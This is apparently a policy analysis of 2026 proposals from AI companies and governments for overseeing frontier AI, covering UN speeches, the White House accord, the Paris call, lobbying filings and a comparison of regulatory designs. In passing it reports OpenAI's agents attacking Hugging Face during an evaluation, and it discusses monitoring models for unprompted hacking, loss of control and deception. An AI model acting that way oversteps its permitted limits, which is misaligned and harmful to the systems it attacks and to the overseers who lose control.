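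Clark's co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed too, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reported that Microsoft employees had also signed, so staff from all five companies signed.

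The signatories agreed on little else in their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

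Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) includes a longer version of OpenAI's statement in Chinese. In it, OpenAI hoped to join other laboratories and the open-source community in work led by the US government, whereas the employees had asked the government only to support the effort.

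These endorsements required little of the companies, because the letter was a request for government action and set no conditions for the companies. Huxiu reported that Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day, saying it was more dangerous to preach AI doom and centralise control, although his chief scientist had signed the letter.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

In early September the United States persuaded the G20 countries to back a very different approach. At a meeting in North Carolina, their representatives endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Altman attended and, along with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, supported the American call for faster adoption and hands-off regulation, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.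 ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea for a country as refusing electricity.

Three weeks later, on 23 September, Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He could reasonably hold both views, since OpenAI has long wanted light rules for ordinary AI and stricter ones for the most dangerous systems. But governments that follow the Carolina Principles would have trouble setting up the stricter rules, which need someone to administer them.

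Altman asked the Council for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei's requests were more specific. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), they were:

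- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- stronger systems of evaluation and verification;
- international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans states from developing biological weapons by any means, so another ban would add little by itself, at least for states. But the convention has no inspectorate, which is why Amodei's request for verification matters more. Press reports of the meeting don't mention either man saying who would do the verifying or calling for an international agency.

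Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, had gone further the day before in a joint statement at the General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that they proposed that UN members explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The proposed institution is close to the one OpenAI's founders had described in 2023, but without the power to restrict a model's deployment. Neither Altman nor Amodei is known to have endorsed the proposal the next day, when they could have done so in front of the Council's five permanent members.

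At both Council meetings, the idea of an agency came from the UN or its members, and the companies asked for something narrower. But the companies' requests grew. In 2023 Clark wanted governments to learn how to test AI, and by 2026 Amodei was asking for common testing standards and stronger verification.

The United States rejected anything like a global regulator. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios wanted the UN to help countries share best practices and build their own expertise.

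Clark made a similar point about understanding in 2023, when it was a good reason to wait. It is less convincing now that several governments have institutes that test frontier models. Kratsios's answer also leaves other countries with no way to check American companies, which make most of the systems those countries are worried about.

Britain was more sympathetic. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but did not say whether Britain wanted a new institution.

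The executives' request for incident reporting was the most likely to be met, because the United States and China were already discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Both men also told the Council that they would slow down if they had to, but ABC News noted that both their companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace the week before.

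### The White House accord

Six days after the Council met, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, along with Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft was the only one of the five companies that did not sign, though Satya Nadella attended, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

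The one-page accord describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, including hacking into other systems unprompted. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

These layers would catch some failures that a company's engineers might miss or prefer not to mention. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could hire different auditors, test for different things, and both report success. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might in time reduce this problem.

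Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The accord set no timetable, and the signatories agreed on their first deadlines only on 3 December. Those deadlines concern the companies' own teams, auditors and controls. None of the four layers gives another country a role, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both just asked the Security Council for international standards.

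### The Paris call

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith, to discuss AI safety in person and by video. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the list from the Canadian prime minister's office.

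| | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Missing from the five | Microsoft | Google, Meta |
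| Outside checks | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent experts, under a common framework still to be developed |
| Deadlines | None in the text; first ones agreed in December | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None announced |
| International body | None | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation |

Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, apparently by mistake. Libnanews (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. One company from each country signed anyway, Synthesia from Britain and Sakana AI from Japan.

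The Paris call includes much more cooperation between countries than the White House accord does. Governments, developers and researchers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, building on an existing international network of government testers. They would test for malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for loss of control. They would also publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, according to ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's statement, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Outsiders could then compare different companies' models, which is very hard when every company chooses its own tests.

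Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build shutdown mechanisms into them. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. That would help turn liability, which Zuckerberg relies on, into a real deterrent, but Meta did not sign.

The signatories will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. This is a very cautious promise, because they commit only to studying the idea and a "mechanism" could be an agency or something much less formal. It still goes further towards an international body than any text the five companies signed at the AI summits.

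Libnanews noted that the French presidency's statement contains no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. His concern is reasonable because nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep their promises. If OpenAI withheld a model from independent experts, for instance, the other signatories could complain, but no body would be responsible for handling the complaint.

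The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call, which is a bigger problem than its loose wording. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent, according to figures from a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. All other countries, including the six that signed, share the remaining tenth. The governments that signed have little direct control over frontier training, so the call's value depends mostly on whether Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI keep their word.

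Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Under them, the two companies must hire auditors and have promised to share some results with the world, but neither text sets up an outside authority that can act on what the auditors find.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the rest of the G20 into an agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he would use the country's presidency of the group to seek a global deal on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave more details of what he calls the Manchester Compact. It would have four "guardrails":

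- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Altman and Amodei had requested much of this at the Security Council. The second guardrail covers the incident reports they asked for, and the third resembles the evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company. Burnham has not said who would appoint the experts or what would happen if they found a serious problem.

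Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November about the pace of progress and what governments should do, and planned to speak to Altman, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Hassabis has supported the compact. Amodei and Altman do not appear to have taken a public position on it by early December, though both had asked for much of its content two months earlier. There is little to endorse yet, since few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

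The timetable is also slow. Burnham wants leaders to agree at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, although he admitted that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Amodei feared that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, a period that will end before the summit.

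Burnham will need the consent of both the United States and China for a deal covering the whole G20. One person familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing" instead. American companies could join such a coalition without their government, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did in Paris. But Burnham must first take over the presidency from Trump at a summit in Florida in December, where the leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles, which include advice against new AI regulators.

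## Do the companies' formal submissions match their leaders' speeches?

Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have mostly asked officials for the same things their leaders called for in public. Google and OpenAI have been less consistent. In 2025 Google wanted a company's models to be tested in depth only by its home government, while Demis Hassabis was calling for international standards. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that it supported licences for the most capable models, as Sam Altman had in the Senate. But in 2025 it asked for a voluntary scheme and protection from state laws.

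In a formal submission, a company asks a particular official for a particular decision, whereas an executive can raise an idea in a speech without asking anyone to act on it. Submissions are therefore a better guide to what a company will lobby for. They aren't always a better guide to what the chief executive believes, because policy staff write them with the reader in mind.

### OpenAI's paper for Brussels

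In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for global regulation. The report drew on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers might put it to risky uses. The Act places much heavier duties on high-risk systems. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work.

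The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk, although it gave their developers separate duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on these developers, so OpenAI was probably not solely responsible for the outcome.

OpenAI replied that it had commented on an earlier draft at the request of European policymakers, and that the Act had changed substantially since then. It also said it supported the EU's goal of making AI safe.

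The dates support this reply. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before its founders proposed an agency for much stronger systems. That agency would have exempted GPT-3 too. On 24 May 2023, two days after the founders published their proposal, Altman said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He backed down within days, but his initial threat is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because the Act was the closest thing to binding international regulation of AI at the time.

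### Licences, registration and the United Nations

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked in April 2023 how the government could hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI replied the month after Altman's Senate testimony and took the same position, supporting registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Microsoft also supported licensing, as it had in its May blueprint.

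Google disagreed with both. It opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to advise the regulators that already supervised banks, hospitals and other industries. A company that opposes a single AI regulator at home is unlikely to lobby for an international one. Hassabis nevertheless suggested three international bodies four months later.

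Anthropic asked for better tests, outside experts to attack models before release, and a system for registering large training runs in advance. It did not ask for licences. These proposals fit Dario Amodei's Senate testimony the next month.

In a later NTIA consultation, this one on open-weight models, Meta (2024) cited the UN as a supporter of open-source AI. It wrote that the UN and many governments in poorer countries hoped open models would help them meet development goals, and pointed to a US-led General Assembly resolution. Meta used the UN's authority to argue for wider access, much as Yann LeCun did at the Security Council that December.

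NTIA wanted advice on American policy. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which António Guterres set up in October 2023, was a more natural place to ask for an international agency because its main task was designing international institutions. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their companies.

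The advisory body published an interim report in December 2023 and invited written comments. None of the five companies is known to have asked for an agency in response. In its final report of September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small UN office. It did not yet recommend an agency, but said governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

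### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 tested whether the companies would accept binding rules that a government was ready to impose. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

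These duties were lighter than the licences OpenAI and Microsoft had supported in 2023, because developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision.

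Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. Microsoft seems to have stayed out of the public argument. Anthropic asked for changes in July and got several of them. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

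OpenAI's position may have been consistent, since Altman had asked senators for a federal agency, and a company can want a national rule without wanting separate state ones. The best evidence of whether OpenAI still wanted a strict national rule is what it asked for when the White House invited suggestions six months later.

### Five answers to the White House

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on 6 February 2025 on a US government plan intended to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". All five companies responded. OpenAI does not mention an international agency in its filing, and Google does not include one in its summary of proposals. Press accounts of the other three filings report no request for one.

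| Company | International standards | Allies | Export controls | Federal pre-emption | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promote American companies' interests in standards bodies | A "Compact for AI" on infrastructure and security | Let more countries buy chips freely; keep China out | Yes, for companies that join a voluntary scheme | Not mentioned |
| Google | Technical standards through the International Organization for Standardization | Joint work on national-security risks | Reduce the burden on cloud companies; improve enforcement | Yes, for laws affecting frontier models | Not among its main proposals |
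| Anthropic | None reported | Agreements to prevent chip smuggling | Tighten them | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | None reported | More countries with free access to chips | Export the best chips only to certified data centres | None reported | None reported |
| Meta | None reported | None reported | None on open models | Objected to fragmented state rules | None reported |

Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's filing, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would let officials test their models. In return, they would get classified warnings about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including from state laws on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such a law and noted that Congress would have to pass legislation to override the states.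 He counted 781 state AI bills so far that year.

After telling California that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government, OpenAI asked the federal government for a voluntary scheme. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading companies had already volunteered for testing under President Biden.

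On foreign policy, Lehane started from Biden's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. He wanted to open the top tier to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles". China and a few countries aligned with it would remain in the lowest tier, with no access. The allies' Compact for AI would give its members easier access to capital and supply chains. Members would also agree on common standards to protect data centres and the technology from theft by rivals, but these standards would not include checks on whether a model was safe.

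The filing matches Altman's more recent statements, since he had asked for a similar coalition in July 2024. Lehane also suggested developing "hardware-enabled mechanisms", or security features built into chips, to stop countries from passing the chips on to China. Similar features could help an inspectorate, because they might let a government confirm where a rival's chips are and what they are doing, but Lehane did not propose that use.

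Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) also asked for federal pre-emption. Google argued that technical standards may work better than definitions and thresholds written into law, because standards keep up with the technology. It wanted the United States to work with industry and "aligned countries" on ways to identify the national-security risks of frontier models. According to Meyer, it also wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government would evaluate its models in depth.

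That norm would rule out inspectors like the IAEA's. It could also stop Britain's institute from testing American models in depth. Hassabis told TIME the following month that the world needed international standards. That is compatible with Google's request as long as each government tests only its own companies. A year later he described nearly that system, with national institutes feeding into an international body. Google's filing includes the national half of his plan and gives other countries little way to check the results.

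Of the companies' filings, Anthropic's is the closest to its chief executive's public position. Anthropic wanted to tighten the diffusion rule's limits on the middle tier and to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that it also wanted agreements with other countries against smuggling, and federal facilities to test models for cyber and biological dangers. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic used this to argue that the government should be able to quickly test foreign models as well as American ones.

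According to PYMNTS's summary, Microsoft's main requests were for electricity, government data, worker training and laws against deepfake fraud. Brad Smith had set out the company's views on chips in a separate blog post in February, asking for more countries in the top tier and more money to enforce a rule that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the US government has certified as secure. In 2023 he had also wanted the government to license data centres, but mainly to supervise dangerous models, whereas the 2025 certification was meant to keep chips away from Chinese customers.

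Meta's filing was mostly about open models. It told the White House that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds", according to Platformer. Mark Zuckerberg had made much the same argument in July 2024.

### What does silence on an agency prove?

The companies were answering the American government about American policy. Officials had asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and limited responses to 15 pages. After J. D. Vance's speech in Paris a few weeks earlier, arguing for a global inspectorate would have wasted a page, whatever the chief executive thought of the idea.

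This objection is mostly right, but the National Science Foundation's notice allowed comments on any relevant AI policy topic and listed "international collaboration" as one of them. OpenAI and Google both wrote at some length about other countries, and asked for allies, markets and standards. Their filings show that an agency was not among their priorities with this audience, but they don't show that the companies' leaders had given up on the idea.

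OpenAI's two American submissions make a better comparison, because the objection applies equally to both. The company supported licences in 2023 and a voluntary scheme in 2025. The first administration had asked about accountability and the second about dominance, and OpenAI evidently adjusted its answer to suit. But if it still wanted licences, it could have asked for them on national security grounds, the grounds on which Anthropic argued for testing. The 2025 filing is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI had changed its position on national regulation, but weak evidence of its position on an international agency.

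### The European code of practice

In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, the EU asked companies to cooperate with an authority outside the United States. The code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Under the safety chapter, developers must assess severe risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

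OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google signed the code, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta's refusal was consistent with its earlier statements about regulating AI development.

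The Act binds every developer that sells in the EU, whether or not it signs the code, so signing is a smaller commitment than it may seem. A company that signs gets a simpler way to show that it complies, and one that refuses, as Meta did, must find another way.

The law itself matters more to the question of an agency, because from August 2026 it allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand information about a model, evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The office's authority is limited to the EU market, but no other body set up by several states has come so close to the powers that OpenAI's founders described in 2023. Google signed the EU's code of practice even though it had asked Washington four months earlier to discourage foreign governments from evaluating American models in depth.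 The companies evidently accept foreign oversight when refusing would mean losing a large market or facing a harder route to compliance.

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI signed the European code, its executive Chris Lehane asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's planned safety rules if it had signed the code or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

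The objection about American consultations applies less strongly to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, because OpenAI chose the subject itself. The blueprint is about a federal framework, but it also discusses other countries.

The blueprint has three parts. First, Congress would adopt the requirements already developed in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish how they manage them, hire an independent auditor every year, protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

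Second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body and successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would become permanent. Once it had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes, but OpenAI ruled out any power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

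Third, the government would prepare society for AI's dangers, for instance by investing in biological and cyber defences. It would also tighten export controls, because OpenAI thought an American lead in computing power would benefit safety as well as the economy.

OpenAI had changed its requests considerably since March 2025. The blueprint would make testing compulsory, and it treated state laws as a template rather than a burden. OpenAI had previously proposed protection from liability as a reward for taking part, but it now said that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". The blueprint is still weaker than the licensing proposed in 2023, because a licensing agency can refuse to grant a licence.

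It would also catch only some incidents. Incident reporting would cover deployed models, but the next month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Certified outside assessors would periodically review powerful systems that companies use internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). A review every few months would probably come too late to stop an attack that lasted three days.

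OpenAI wanted democratic countries to develop compatible rules, share information through trusted channels and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. It hoped that the existing network of AI safety institutes would eventually help governments judge "whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That is a modest form of verification, but more than OpenAI had asked for in 2025. The blueprint proposes no new international body, though Altman proposed one to the G7 leaders at lunch fifteen days later.

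Timing explains only part of the gap. Altman's forum would certify companies, which is worthwhile only if the certifier can refuse. CAISI is the obvious body to do this work for American companies, but under the blueprint it would have no power to fail a model. Other governments would benefit from learning what CAISI had found, but they would have to rely on OpenAI or its competitors to act on it.

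### What would make the blueprint work?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed commentary with the same title as the blueprint, examined what it would take to put OpenAI's plan into practice. The main worry of Fatima Faisal Khan, who works at the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, is that Congress could override state laws too early. It can do that in a single vote, but the tests, trained assessors and measurements that are supposed to replace those laws could take years. California's law, which is already in force, could then disappear before CAISI is able to do its job.

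OpenAI partly answers this, because it wanted Congress to override state laws only once the federal framework was "in place". That could mean when the president signs it or when CAISI can test models, and the two dates might be years apart. Congress could remove the ambiguity by letting state laws lapse only after CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

Khan also objects that much of the plan depends on measuring things that nobody yet knows how to measure. Experts have no agreed test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it will measure. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. As a warning, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents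 companies must report.

The deadline creates another weakness. Suppose CAISI has enough staff for one thorough evaluation a month, and three companies finish new models in the same month. Two of them could release their models unevaluated without breaking any rule. The requirement therefore means little unless CAISI can keep up with every frontier company. Khan suggests that, with only about five such companies, the government might do better to run the periodic assessments itself than to build up a private industry of assessors.

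She thinks Congress could adopt the transparency part soonest, because companies already publish safety frameworks that could serve as models. But each company would write its own report and decide which parts to withhold as trade secrets or security risks. She recommends that companies file a complete copy with a regulator, who could check what the public version leaves out.

Khan calls the plan one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer, and thinks its main value may be to show how much work it leaves to the government. She contrasts it with the framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release. The companies' leaders differed in the same way in November, when only Amodei named an enforcer.

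### From three states to the world

On 15 July 2026 Lehane explained how the blueprint and Altman's forum were supposed to fit together. He called the approach "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws until these amounted to a national standard, Congress would make that standard federal law, and the United States would use it as the basis for a global framework.

He credited California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. He wanted other states to copy these elements and add little else. He wrote that states should leave national-security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. This division of labour is reasonable, but it also protects OpenAI from stricter state rules, which it had objected to in SB 1047.

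The three states' rules are mainly about disclosure, incident reports and audits. A global framework based on them could make companies more open everywhere and would be much easier for governments to accept than foreign inspectors. It would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model unless Congress or the forum's members added that power.

The step from state laws to a national standard also differs from the step to an international one, because Congress can override a state that refuses to follow the national standard, while no legislature can override a country. Lehane called federal legislation a strong foundation for the international effort, and noted that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea had joined the G7 discussion of that effort. Those countries had no part in writing the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Whether they accept the resulting standards will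 depend on how much they want access to American models and how much they trust the US government not to cut it off.

OpenAI has also started on a less political route. It says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the non-profit Linux Foundation. Appia will turn existing standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use in any country, so that national institutions can trust one another's results. Microsoft had recommended something similar in 2024. Governments could use these criteria whether or not they joined a US-led forum, but neither Appia nor its assessors could force a company to be tested.

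Lehane's sequence cannot get far without Congress, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

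## How would the proposed bodies handle the same dangerous model?

In July 2026 Axios concluded that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis basically agreed on how to regulate frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release, and a US-led body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, saw the same agreement but thought the three differed on how much power Washington should have. A hypothetical case shows that they also differ on when anyone should step in, and lets us compare their proposals with the authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

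Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to launch it in three weeks. Its own testers discover that the model can guide somebody with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The case comes in three versions:

- An American company plans to sell access to the model and keep the files on its own computers.
- A Chinese company plans to publish the weights for anyone to download.
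- An American company will not release the model at all. In three weeks it will start using the model to build a successor.

Assume that each body exists as its author described it, and that the model is above whatever threshold applies.

### The American company that sells access

The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 could inspect the company, test the model and restrict its deployment. But they did not say that developers must report bad test results, so the authority would learn of this model's results only if its inspectors looked in time. It might then allow only a few vetted laboratories to use the model. The founders did not say what would happen if the company launched it anyway.

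Altman's forum would audit companies regularly, but accounts of his article mention no check before a model is launched, so a model finished between audits could be released unexamined. He wanted elected representatives to make the rules but did not say who would apply them to a single model. The forum could withhold technology from a company that broke the rules, but that is a weak threat to a company that made the technology itself. If Congress had also adopted the blueprint OpenAI published in June, a federal centre would have evaluated the model, but the company would still have decided whether to launch it.

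Hassabis's standards body would be the most likely to learn of the danger in time. He wants laboratories to share new models up to 30 days before release, so the body might already have had this model for nine days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that shared its model two days before the launch would comply. The company could ignore a bad result while the tests were voluntary, but once they were compulsory, it could not deploy a failed model in the United States.

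Anthropic (2026) described Amodei's agency in detail in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside his June essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a dangerous test result would not count as one. The definition covers only theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual harm, and certain cases of lost control or deception.

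The company would instead describe the result in a system card, a public report due when the model is released, so the agency might first learn of the problem on launch day unless an outside evaluator or a whistleblower told it sooner.

Anthropic offers several options for what the agency could do next. Under one of them, it could not act on its own view of the danger. It could step in only if:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
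- the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or the evaluator had found that its models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

On a literal reading, the agency would have to wait for the launch, because a model three weeks from launch is not yet deployed. Amodei, however, wrote that the government should be able to block a release as well as reverse it. After the launch, the agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases make it restrict access to the dangerous model. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for any of these remedies, perhaps with temporary orders if a catastrophe were imminent.

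These limits are reasonable, because an official who could block any model on a hunch could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. The delay also matters less when a company sells access to its model, because the company can switch the model off. But under these limits, the agency cannot overrule the company and its evaluator if both conclude that the model's filters for biological questions are good enough. Anthropic worries that companies will choose lenient evaluators and suggests assigning evaluators at random when the stakes are high.

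The table gives the results for all three companies. "Not stated" means that the proposal does not answer the question.

| Design | Company | Who learns of the problem | Who decides | What the body can order | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 authority | US, sells access | The authority, if it inspects in time | The authority; voting rules not stated | Limits on deployment; tighter security | Not stated |
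| | China, publishes weights | The authority, if China has joined; membership not stated | The authority, on the same condition | The same, which could include a ban on publication | Not stated |
| | US, internal use | The authority, if it inspects in time | The authority | Tighter security; limits on internal use not stated | Not stated |
| Altman's US-led forum | US, sells access | Auditors, if an audit falls in time | Not stated | Not stated | Loss of access to shared technology |
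| | China, publishes weights | Nobody in the forum, unless China joins | Not stated | Not stated | No access to shared technology |
| | US, internal use | Not stated whether audits cover such models | Not stated | Not stated | Loss of access to shared technology |
| Hassabis's standards body | US, sells access | The body, up to 30 days before release | The company at first, later the body | Nothing at first; later, no US deployment without a pass | Nothing stated at first; later, exclusion from the US market |
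| | China, publishes weights | The body, if the company submits the model | The company at first; later the body, for the US market | The same; not stated whether a download counts as US deployment | The same |
| | US, internal use | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated for one model; a coordinated slowdown of all Frontier Labs | Not stated |
| Amodei's federal agency (June 2026) | US, sells access | The evaluator; the agency and the public by launch day | The agency or a court, relying on others' findings | Fines, a ban on further deployments, restricted access | Penalties tied to global revenue for missed duties; defiance of a ban not stated |
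| | China, publishes weights | Not stated for foreign developers | Not stated | Nothing specific to published weights | Not stated |
| | US, internal use | The evaluator; the public within about six months | The agency or a court, if its powers extend to internal use | Not stated whether a ban covers internal use | Penalties for missed reports |

### Should release or training trigger the rules?

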